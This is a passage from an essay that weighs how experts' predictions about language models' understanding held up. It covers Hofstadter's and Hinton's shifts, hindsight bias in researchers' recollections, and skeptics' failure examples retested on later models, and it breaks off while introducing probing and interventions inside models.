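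The first step is the best supported. A model's words track the world indirectly, through the people who wrote its training text, whereas the 1960s program chose words at random, which broke any such link. But tracking the world may not settle what a symbol means. Hofstadter pointed out in 1979 that the strings also fit a second reading, in which p means "equals" and q means "taken from", so that 2 equals 3 taken from 5. This is a small example of the objection that several networks of concepts could fit the same text.

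The step from meaning to ideas is weaker. A thermometer's reading tracks the temperature reliably for years, but hardly anyone thinks a thermometer has ideas. Hofstadter could reasonably reply that a thermometer tracks only one thing, and that thought and consciousness come in degrees. But then "some degree" could be almost none, and the argument gives no way to measure the degree.

Hofstadter was therefore applying a standard for meaning that he had published 44 years earlier. He had changed his mind only about whether an existing system met it, and better models ought to cause that sort of change.

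The models' design did pose a problem for Hofstadter's theory. He told Kim he would never have expected deep thinking from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and that this made him suspect the human mind was less complex than he had believed. A language model does have a loop of a sort, because each token it writes goes back into its input, but in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does not count this as self-reference. Aaronson recalls that he and many other young readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* concluded that self-reference would be the secret of intelligence. He observes that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into them. This is strong evidence against those readers' conclusion, but it is less clearly a problem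 for Hofstadter's position in 2022, when he said that a strange loop was necessary for consciousness and that concepts might develop without one.

### Whether "reversal" is the right word

Kim's interview appeared on 29 June 2023. On 8 July *The Atlantic* published *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI*, in which Hofstadter (2023) sounded skeptical of language models again. A reader had asked GPT-4 to write a page in Hofstadter's voice about why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. It produced sentences about a "passion for uncovering hidden connections" and an "intricate tapestry of ideas". The real story began with a paperback about Gödel's proof that he found at 14, and included a 32-page letter to a friend in 1972 and a remark by his father that the manuscript needed pictures. GPT-4's page left all of this out, contained no jokes, and did not mention Achilles or the Tortoise, the main characters in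 the book's dialogues. Hofstadter called the result "a travesty from top to bottom". He wrote that language models do not think up original ideas and instead rehash words from their training data.

A bad imitation of Hofstadter's voice is weak evidence about whether a model thinks, since a person who knew him only by reputation might have written something similar. But his remark about original ideas applies to language models in general, and it is hard to reconcile with what he had told Kim. He also stressed that these systems had never experienced anything in the real world outside text. In the interview, he had not treated that lack of experience as an obstacle to meaning.

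Hofstadter's public comments, in print and on air, supported both sides of the question within about two weeks. On 13 July the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks reported a telephone call in which Hofstadter said that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could". Hofstadter has long held that intelligence consists in finding the essence of a situation, usually by analogy. He told Brooks that AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time, and asked how anyone could then say that it lacked understanding.

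| Date | What Hofstadter said about existing systems | What he said about the future |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Google Translate understands nothing | Machines with human ideas and emotions are "extremely far away" |
| June 2022 | GPT-3 has no concepts | Consciousness is at least decades away, "but please don't hold me to this" |
| June 2023 | ChatGPT's symbols have some meaning, so there is some thinking | AI may eclipse people in five years, or 20, or he has "no idea" |
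| 8 July 2023 | GPT-4 rehashes words from its training data | If people widely trust such systems, they will undermine truth itself |
| July 2025 | Passages that readers send him show no genuine thinking | No forecast |

The last row comes from a letter by Hofstadter. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, published it with Hofstadter's permission in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (2025). Hofstadter was answering someone who believed they had found consciousness in a chatbot, and said he had received dozens of similar emails. The chatbots' passages struck him as "empty and flat", full of jargon about recursion that sounded like science fiction about robots. He wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy and the fear of death.

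That is a much stricter requirement than having symbols that track the world, so the letter seems to be a move back towards scepticism. It is good evidence that in 2025 Hofstadter doubted chatbots were conscious, but it leaves open whether he had withdrawn the claim about meaning. He was judging ChatGPT's speeches about its own awakening, and he did not mention the argument he had made to Kim. Someone could find those speeches hollow and still believe that ChatGPT's sentences mean something.

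People on either side of the debate could find support in Douglas Hofstadter's statements. The Decoder first placed him among the "AI doomers" in *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), then added his *Atlantic* essay in an update. Mind Matters, published by a centre that defends human exceptionalism, welcomed his letter in *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* (2025).

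Only a small part of this was a reversal. Hofstadter had always believed that machines could think in principle; he told Mitchell in 2014 that the "enemy" in his early career had been people like Searle who said it was impossible. His fear also predated 2023. The comparison with cockroaches, which Brooks and others quoted as a sign of his new outlook, dates from 2017 at the latest. He could consistently say that GPT-3 had no concepts and that a later model had some, because they were different programs.

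Of his claims, the 2018 forecast fared worst. He had said that much more data would bring machines no closer to understanding, and that networks relating words to words fell short of having ideas. Five years later he credited such a network with having ideas. He could still argue that the extra data wasn't responsible, since ChatGPT also had a new design and training from human ratings, but his 2018 essay gave readers no reason to expect that those changes would be enough.

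### Geoffrey Hinton's change about timing

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies today's neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had changed his mind mostly about when machines would overtake people, though many people took him for another expert who had changed his mind about what language models are.

Hinton has believed for about 40 years that neural networks can capture meaning. In an experiment he published in 1986, he wrote out the relationships in two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts of the form "Colin has-father James". He trained a small network on 100 of the facts to predict the third item from the first two. Each person was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about the people except these facts. During training it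 developed internal units that responded to a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, because these features helped it predict. It could complete most of the four facts that Hinton had held back. He has since described this network as a tiny language model. Bender and Koller would say that it learned only how the symbols relate to one another, which is true, but Hinton thinks that meaning consists of features like these and their interactions.

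Hinton was much less sure that existing methods would lead to human-level intelligence. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he expected it "no sooner than 2070". In 2017, as Quartz noted, he said he was "deeply suspicious" of methods that need huge numbers of examples, when people learn from far fewer. He was criticizing backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how to adjust a network's parameters, which he had helped to make famous.

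In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Two days later he estimated five to 20 years, "without much confidence". His earlier view is also on record in a remark he made in 2015. The latest date in his new range, 2043, was at least 27 years sooner than he had expected then.

He gave several reasons in interviews that month. Language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain, yet he said GPT-4 knew far more facts than any one person. He thought backpropagation, which he had wanted to replace, might therefore be a better learning procedure than the brain's. Identical copies of a digital model can also be trained on different data and then pool the changes to their parameters, while people share knowledge slowly, through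 language. He told *Wired* that for years he had said it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny, but then a Google model explained one he had made up.

The joke is the clearest case of a failed prediction about capabilities, though Hinton could no longer remember which joke it was. The comparison of connections is more speculative, because knowing many facts is only one part of intelligence and a brain connection and a network parameter may not do comparable work. Hinton has also been too optimistic about AI, most famously about radiologists, so the fact that his old dates were too late doesn't make his new ones reliable. In August 2025 he gave the same range of five to 20 years that he had given two years earlier, which made his expected dates two years later.

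Hinton and Hofstadter are often cited together, but their statements in 2023 were not fully independent. Hofstadter told Kim that he had seen an interview in which Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work. The fact that both men became alarmed that spring is weaker evidence if Hinton influenced Hofstadter.

### What researchers remember

Few researchers have published as much about their expectations as these two. For most of the field, the evidence comes from interviews in which people look back, and these are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had seen it coming. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this bias in 1975, in *"I Knew It Would Happen"*. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao.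 Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for its 2025 oral history. One of their memories fits the written record poorly. Julian Michael described his 2020 blog post as a "takedown", but the post is mild. Readers can sometimes check the other memories against texts from the time.

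Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, remembers getting access to GPT-3 in 2020 and planning to embarrass it. He expected it to fail his logic questions, which would show his colleagues that it had merely memorised the things that impressed them. After repeated attempts, he had to tell the group that GPT-3 was "definitely much more than a party trick". This was a small experiment in which a prediction made in advance turned out to be wrong. No published text records what he expected, but Potts and his co-authors wrote in the Stanford report of 2021 that scepticism about future models might be premature, which supports his account of where he ended up. His account is also limited to what GPT-3 could do, and a model's ability to answer logic questions doesn't settle whether its words have meaning.

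Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin gave up even less, withdrawing a forecast but keeping his theory. He thought in 2017 that the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models, was the wrong way to process language, and he told Quanta Magazine that he still thinks so. He did not foresee that a "very conceptually wrong model" could do amazing things when trained on enough data. His former student Nazneen Rajani confirms that he was unimpressed at the time. She remembers a reading group where his response to the transformer paper was roughly "Meh", while she and others thought it looked like a turning point. Her memory of her own foresight is what hindsight bias would produce, though it may be accurate.

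Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania gave GPT-3 the problems his recent doctoral students had solved in their dissertations, and realised that he could perhaps reproduce five years of a student's research in a month. He calls this a "career-existential crisis". He was describing what the model could do, and said nothing about whether it understood. He says of ChatGPT, "I didn't predict it. I don't think anyone did." Sam Bowman, then at New York University, says in the same oral history that he had already seen from benchmark results that scale was the main source of progress. Either one of them is wrong about what people expected, or they mean different things by "predict". The 2022 survey showed that researchers were poor judges of what their colleagues believed even at the time.

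Liam Dugan was a doctoral student at the same university when he received that survey at a conference. He read it on his phone and thought that the people behind some of its statements sounded like "nutcases", especially those who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. He brushed them off, and most respondents shared his doubt that scaling would be enough. His story implies that he took those people more seriously after ChatGPT came out, though he never says that he came to agree with them.

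Tal Linzen, who had worked on both the entailment proofs and the argument about Peano, told Quanta Magazine that five, seven or ten years earlier he would never have thought that a language model would follow a typed instruction, and he doubted that anyone would have. This is easy to believe for ten years earlier but doubtful for five, because Bender and Koller were already discussing in 2020 how adding "tl;dr" to an article could get GPT-2 to summarize it. That trick is crude compared with a modern chatbot, but it does show how easily people can misremember by a year or two when something would have surprised them.

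Hindsight bias normally makes people think they predicted events better than they did. Potts, Mooney and Linzen admit they were surprised, which makes them more credible than someone who claims to have seen it all coming. But other pressures encourage stories of changed minds. A magazine looking for turning points will favour people who have one to describe, and a change of mind makes a better story if the person began as a firm sceptic.

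A change in someone's work is also easy to mistake for a change in their beliefs. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers about how the field shifts from one approach to another. The interviewees described recurring cycles, but also unprecedented changes, including in benchmark culture and shared software. Gururaja and colleagues compared these accounts with citations, authorship and language in the field's published papers, a check that Quanta's oral history lacks. Because they were studying methods and incentives, their interviews do not record who came to believe that models understand, but they help explain why researchers might move to language models without believing this.

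Two of Quanta's interviewees describe this happening. Anna Rogers, now at the IT University of Copenhagen, remembers that her research group decided to work on BERT because it was trending, and that as a young researcher she went along. She still denies that language is a solved problem. Rajani was working at the AI company Hugging Face when ChatGPT appeared. Within days her manager told her that the company had fired some of its researchers, and that to stay she should choose between building base models and training them to follow instructions. Someone who read only the titles of these researchers' papers could easily conclude that they had changed their minds.

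### Changes towards scepticism

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, seems at first to have changed her mind in the opposite direction from Potts. She told Quanta Magazine that GPT-2's common-sense knowledge was close to useless but that GPT-3's was about two-thirds good, which excited her. In late 2023 she published work showing that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly. She said it was as if she had "hurt their baby". She spent most of 2024 studying the limits of language models and found herself turning into "the negative naysayer", a role she thought important but did not want permanently.

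Choi could be impressed that GPT-3 was right two-thirds of the time and still think that people were exaggerating what GPT-4 could do. Her account shows a change in what she studied, and in which side other people put her on, more clearly than a change in what she believed. Her finding that models were poor at long multiplication also concerned the models of 2023, and did not show that later models would be poor at it too.

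Ilya Sutskever's change of mind is better documented. A co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, he gave two long interviews to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In March 2023 he argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, and that models trained this way might surpass people. In November 2025 he said that models generalise far worse than people do, and that increasing scale a hundredfold would not transform them. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It introduced a second one, and when he complained about that, it brought back the first. It was unclear why a system that did so well on difficult tests would make such mistakes. He concluded that the field needed new ideas and was returning to an "age of research".

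Sutskever was revising a view about engineering. He did not take back what he had said about prediction and understanding, and he still expected a system that could learn as well as a person within five to 20 years, the same range as Hinton's. He had a commercial interest in both positions, first as chief scientist of a company that was scaling up its models and then as head of a much smaller one that was looking for another method. Linzen complained to Quanta Magazine about this kind of interest, saying that some people in the scientific conversation have a stake in a company potentially worth $50 billion. Sutskever's interest is a reason to give more weight to the recurring bug, which other people could look for in their own work, than to his opinion of what it meant.

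## Failures that experts expected to last, tested on later models

Sceptics have often supported their arguments with examples of models getting simple things wrong. Anyone can put the same questions to a later model, which gives a rare chance to check an expert's judgment against what happened. But an example counts as a prediction only if the expert said the failure would last, or explained it in a way that implied it would.

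### Three plus five, and a bear

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. Four contained a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth contained no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". This is the plainest forecast in the paper, because it names a specific task and covers every future model that learns only by predicting text.

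Bender and Koller's forecast failed before they presented it at a conference in July 2020. OpenAI had described GPT-3 that May in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 fits their definition of a language model, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text and tested it without further training. With some worked examples in its input, it got 100% of two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but only about 9% of five-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 must therefore have worked out most of its answers from other sums, even if it added column by column and sometimes failed to carry the one.

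Bender and Koller could reply that a model can produce "eight" without understanding numbers. It could memorise a sum this short, so perhaps they never meant that no model would print the right answer. But if a right answer is not evidence of understanding, it is hard to see why they offered GPT-2's wrong answers as evidence that it did not understand.

Five continuations, each picked at random according to the model's probabilities, were also too few to show what GPT-2 had learned. If GPT-2 had given "eight" a probability of 20%, more than any other number, all five would still have missed it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

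The other appendix gave GPT-2 the octopus's task of answering a woman who asks for help against a bear. GPT-2 replied to a plain request with "You're not going to get away with this!" Bender and Koller then wrote the request as a story in which a man named Robinson asks a survivalist what to do with some sticks. They tried other characters, but this pair gave the best results. The suggestions included punching the bear and running to the store, placing the sticks over one's head until one's heart stops (both from the survivalist), and hugging the bear and dying (from Crocodile Dundee).

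Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 failed because it did not know what the words meant. The chatbots of 2026 give the usual safety advice, which is not to run, to fight back if a black bear attacks, and to play dead if a brown bear does. Robinson did not say what kind of bear he faced, so his question has no single right answer. This is a weaker refutation than GPT-3's sums, because the chatbots were also trained on human ratings and are not "pure" language models. They may also be repeating safety pages from the web. But if a program can learn from such pages what someone facing a bear should do, then text does contain that kind of practical knowledge, and the octopus failed because the messages on his cable had included none of it.

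### Grape juice and the missing questions

*GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports six mistakes GPT-3 made about everyday life. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University who studies common sense. OpenAI had not given him or Marcus access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

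Marcus and Davis also posted all 157 of their tests, which used about 80 prompts, most of them at two settings. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. However, they had first tried their questions on *AI Dungeon*, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions it answered well and kept no record of them. They disclose this in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) and call their totals "essentially meaningless".

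The tests are good evidence that GPT-3 could make absurd mistakes, but they don't show how often it made them. Suppose the testers had dropped one question for every question they kept, and GPT-3 would have answered all the dropped ones well. Its failure rate on the full set would then have been about 22% instead of 45%.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that larger models would fix such mistakes. He tried the six published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and judged four answers right, one doubtful and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by running 80 of their prompts on the newer version.

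| Situation in the prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drinks cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | The person dies | The drink won't taste great but will probably be fine |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half and remove the top half | Turn the table and carry it through |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The cigarette keeps falling on the floor, and a man founds a cremation association | Ash gets into the lemonade |
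| At your birth, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo | You were born in Barcelona (at one setting) or Tokyo (at the other) | You were born in an airplane |
| Six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join | Seven frogs | Five frogs |

The new version wandered off the subject less, but by their strict grading it succeeded on only 50% of the prompts, up from 45% in 2020. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline, as with the frogs. He also used only six questions. A model that got each one right half the time would get at least four right about 34% of the time, so his result is compatible with theirs. Their own comparison was also imprecise. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on the five-point improvement is about 13 points, so there may have been no improvement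 or a considerable one.

The original article came close to a forecast. It attributed the errors to GPT-3 learning correlations between words "and nothing more", and said that more data would make a model more fluent without making it trustworthy. Marcus was more explicit in his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He offered to bet that he and Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, though he said there might be fewer "absolute howlers".

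That was a very safe bet. A system that answers 95% of questions correctly still gets 50 wrong out of 1,000, so two experienced critics could easily find mistakes in a day. Marcus gave no failure rate that would have counted against him, and he said it mattered whether the general problem lasted, not whether particular prompts kept failing. This is a fair standard for reliability, but it makes his view that the models lack a "causal model of the world" almost impossible to test by looking for mistakes. The leading models of 2026 easily answer the six published questions. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), Alexander's second post in the exchange, correctly observed that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had not lasted long.

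### Questions that make no sense

Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tried to catch GPT-3 out with absurd questions. When they asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered 13 October 2017. It also wrote that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin will break into four parts if someone drops a jelly bean on it. In June 2022, Hofstadter cited these answers as evidence that GPT-3 had no concepts. He thought that recognising such absurdities might take a system that could also see, hear and act, though he did not say that every later model would fail.

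*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a version of the test with a prompt warning GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and instructing it to answer those with "yo be real". GPT-3 then gave that reply to many absurd questions and answered ordinary ones normally. The post's supporters concluded that GPT-3 could already tell the two kinds of question apart, but had been playing along like a student who assumes that every exam question has an answer.

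Some commenters on the post were not convinced. One found that GPT-3 also wrote "yo be real" when asked who President Harding's great-grandparents were, a sensible question. It seemed not to distinguish nonsense from questions it couldn't answer. Another got much better results from the same questions by having the software generate many answers and keep the most probable, so the settings caused part of the problem.

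A deeper objection was that the warning made the task easier. Absurd questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model should start by giving any question a very low probability of being nonsense, say 1 in 10,000. Raising that to 80% takes evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsensical question as in a sensible one. If the warning raises the starting probability to one in three, the evidence only has to be eight times as likely. A crude clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same question, might then be enough. So GPT-3's success with the warning did not show that it understood bridges and countries well enough to notice the absurdity unprompted.

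When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a commenter reported that it handled all of Hofstadter and Bender's examples correctly, without any warning in the prompt. It had no camera or body, so the expectation that such a system would need them had failed within six months. A year after his article, Hofstadter was describing the models very differently. ChatGPT was trained on human ratings, which could have taught it to reject a false premise instead of playing along. That would explain the change without any new knowledge of bridges, but it would also mean that GPT-3's silly answers had been poor evidence of what it knew.

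Hofstadter and Bender's question about the world record for walking across the English Channel was less absurd than it looked. A commenter pointed out that an asylum seeker had once walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

### The apple, the stubborn man and the moved table

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) made the more sweeping claim that programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects". Noam Chomsky, an influential linguist, and his co-writers argued that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, because they have no grasp of what could not happen. In their example, someone lets go of an apple. Predicting that it will fall is different from explaining that it would not have fallen without gravity.

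Chomsky and colleagues reported no test in which ChatGPT failed to explain why an apple falls. Chatbots routinely produce such explanations, even for invented situations such as an apple released in an orbiting spacecraft. Chomsky and colleagues could answer that the program is only copying explanations people have written. That may be true of the apple, but it changes their claim from what a program can do to how it does it.

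Their linguistic example was "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers understand this to mean that other people cannot talk to John. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that a program "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They did not report trying this either. Readers who tried it soon found that ChatGPT gave the correct reading. The models of 2026 can also explain the grammar behind it.

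The essay also says that these programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Julie Kallini, Christopher Potts and colleagues tested this prediction in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small models with GPT-2's design on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. Some versions put the words in random order, and one put the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural exactly four words after the verb. No known human language counts words in this way. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Other linguists dispute whether these were the right impossible languages to test, but the result counts against the claim as Chomsky and colleagues stated it.

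The only real conversation with ChatGPT in the essay is about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable. ChatGPT summarised both sides and wrote that it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues saw this as moral indifference caused by a lack of intelligence. But they also wrote that its programmers had restricted it from saying anything new about controversial subjects. If so, its evasiveness shows what OpenAI wanted from it, not what it was capable of. In a comment quoted in Scott Aaronson's *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, found it "a little sad" that a former innovator was trying to block new approaches.

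Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a forecast that was much easier to prove wrong. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he described pushing a table with an object on it, which makes the object move too. He said he believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. ChatGPT answered questions of this kind correctly before the end of the year, and models in 2026 can also explain that the object would be left behind if the table were jerked quickly enough.

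LeCun argued that text leaves out what everyone takes for granted. This is partly true, since few people write that an object on a table moves when the table does. But people do write about carrying tea on trays, and about plates sliding off a table when a ship rolls. A model that combines such passages does not need a sentence about LeCun's exact case. His prediction failed because he overlooked what text implies.

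### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 and developed it with Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They wanted questions that were "Google-proof", meaning that statistics about which words occur together would not reveal the answer. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing only "big" to "small" changes the answer.

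They bet that a machine would need common sense and reasoning to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge, not that no machine would ever pass. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right. Random guessing would have got about 45%, because some questions had more than two possible answers. In 2020, GPT-3 got close to 90% on the original collection of 273 questions. By 2022 Davis was confident that GPT-3 would do well on the schemas, as he writes in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. That year he, Marcus, Morgenstern and others published a history titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

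OpenAI's researchers found that 132 of the schemas were in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format. When they removed the questions that seemed to overlap, its score fell by less than three percentage points, so contamination does not explain most of the success. Cues like those that helped BERT are a more serious worry. In 2019 a team including Yejin Choi built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar questions, and used software to remove those with detectable cues. The best model at the time got 79%, and people got 94%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023, and by 2026 questions like these no longer distinguished the leading models from one another.

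So the designers overestimated how hard the challenge would be for a system trained on text. They may still have been right that passing it takes common sense, depending on whether the models pass by using something that deserves to be called that.

### Why a corrected mistake may prove little

Once a critic publishes a question, it can enter the training data of the next model. Marcus and Davis's *How Not to Test GPT-3*, which Communications of the ACM published in 2023, treats this as a reason to ignore most retests. Its main example is a report by Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, that GPT-3 passed tests of whether children understand false beliefs. In the classic version, a character leaves an object somewhere, another character moves it while the first is away, and the child has to say where the first will look. Marcus and Davis noted that scientific articles had cited the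 two original papers on these tests more than 11,000 times, and that at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. When the object was a bookmark that someone had moved to another page, ChatGPT failed to predict that the book's owner would expect to find it where she had left it.

A company could also correct particular answers by hand. Gary Smith, an economist, had asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and a blog post about his tests is titled *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). But his results show that a single answer proves little. GPT-3 first answered that there was nothing to worry about. When he asked three more times, he got "No, it is not safe", then that it was safe, and also "That depends. Do you have a TV?" Someone who asked only once could have published either a failure or a success.

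Testers can guard against contamination by changing the question. A model that has only memorised the answer about grape juice should fail when someone substitutes apple juice or bleach. Contamination is a strong objection to a retest of six published prompts, but a weak one to GPT-3's results on addition, because very few of those sums appeared in its training data. It is also a weak objection to tests based on LeCun's table example, because people can keep inventing variations with carts, trays and boats.

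Another objection is that GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, and ChatGPT from human ratings, so neither can show what a text-only model learns by prediction alone. This means most of the later successes don't count against Bender and Koller's principle, though GPT-3's sums still do. The objection is a weaker defense of LeCun. OpenAI developed InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, using about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations and about 33,000 with ranked answers, whereas GPT-3 had trained on some 300 billion tokens of text. The raters are much more likely to have taught the model to use what it had already learned than to have supplied the missing physics of tables.

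Neither critics nor defenders tested the models neutrally. Davis describes his later experiments as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and says he left out about ten correct answers to one of his stories. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* retried examples that Marcus had used to criticise GPT-2, but told GPT-3 in the prompt that it was Stephen Hawking, who answers questions "clearly and correctly". GPT-3 then handled them all well. Such a prompt is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the results don't show what it does for someone who just asks. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls a long email exchange in which Marcus, Davis, Hofstadter and the psychologist Steven Pinker were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

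### Failures that lasted longer

The weaknesses that lasted longest were mostly ones that researchers had measured over many cases and connected to a cause. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri, Yejin Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and did much worse with longer numbers. They then gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen in training, but failed on larger ones.

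Their explanation is that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen, and that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, it gets a calculation of *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 steps, that is about 55% when *p* is 0.98 and 97% when *p* is 0.999. On this account, any model should fail once problems are long enough, but how long they have to be depends heavily on *p*.

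In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that GPT-4o struggled to multiply numbers longer than four digits, while o1, which writes out its reasoning, did fairly well up to nine digits. Earlier that year Deng, Choi and Stuart Shieber had trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. They started with examples that included every step and gradually removed the steps during training. This model was smaller than the one that had failed to add three and five, so the basic design had never been the obstacle. In 2026 a leading model can write a one-line program to multiply numbers of any length, so the weakness matters only when the model has to work without a program.

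In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues predicted a different kind of failure. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter. One of their tests was a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely but only 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

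McCoy and colleagues repeated this kind of test on o1 in 2024. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4 on both, but the gap remained. Unlike the critics who collected blunders, McCoy and colleagues had said in advance which questions would be harder and why, and the pattern held for a new type of model. A 2026 model can avoid the problem by writing a program to decode the message. For tasks that a program can't solve, such as judging an unusually worded argument, McCoy and colleagues' reasoning still gives reason to expect some sensitivity to rare wordings.

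*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found a weakness that looks more like a failure of understanding in the everyday sense. Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. One of the models, GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

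The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40% of the time at producing or editing an example of it. They were also wrong on about 27% of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines the use of human exams to test models. A few questions can test a student because people misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, and someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand in other ways, a good exam score is much weaker evidence of what they will do next.

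The study covered models from 2024 and early 2025, only one of which was a reasoning model, so its percentages don't describe the systems of late 2026. In mathematics, the gap between defining a concept and applying it has clearly narrowed. A long proof in Lean applies definitions thousands of times, and the checker rejects it if one application is wrong. No such checker exists for irony or psychological biases, so researchers have to test models on new examples to find out whether they still misapply those concepts.

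## Evidence from inside the models and its effect on opinion

A right answer does not show how a model arrived at it, so critics could always suspect that the model had memorised the answer or used a cue that gave it away. Some researchers therefore began to examine the numbers inside the network. Their results bear on the 2021 claim by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world".

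### Reading a model's state and changing it

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. A probe is a small program that learns to read one piece of information from such a list, for example whether a square on a game board is empty. Researchers train it on lists for which they know the answer, then test it on new ones. A linear probe only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

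A successful probe shows that the numbers inside a model contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a letter's handwriting may reveal that the writer is left-handed, but people reading it for its contents ignore this. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself instead of finding it in the model. If the numbers recorded only every move in a game, a good enough probe could learn the rules and work out the board position.

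An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers alter the numbers partway through the model's calculation so that a probe would read a different fact, then let the model finish. If the output changes to fit the new fact, the model was relying on that information.

### Othello-GPT

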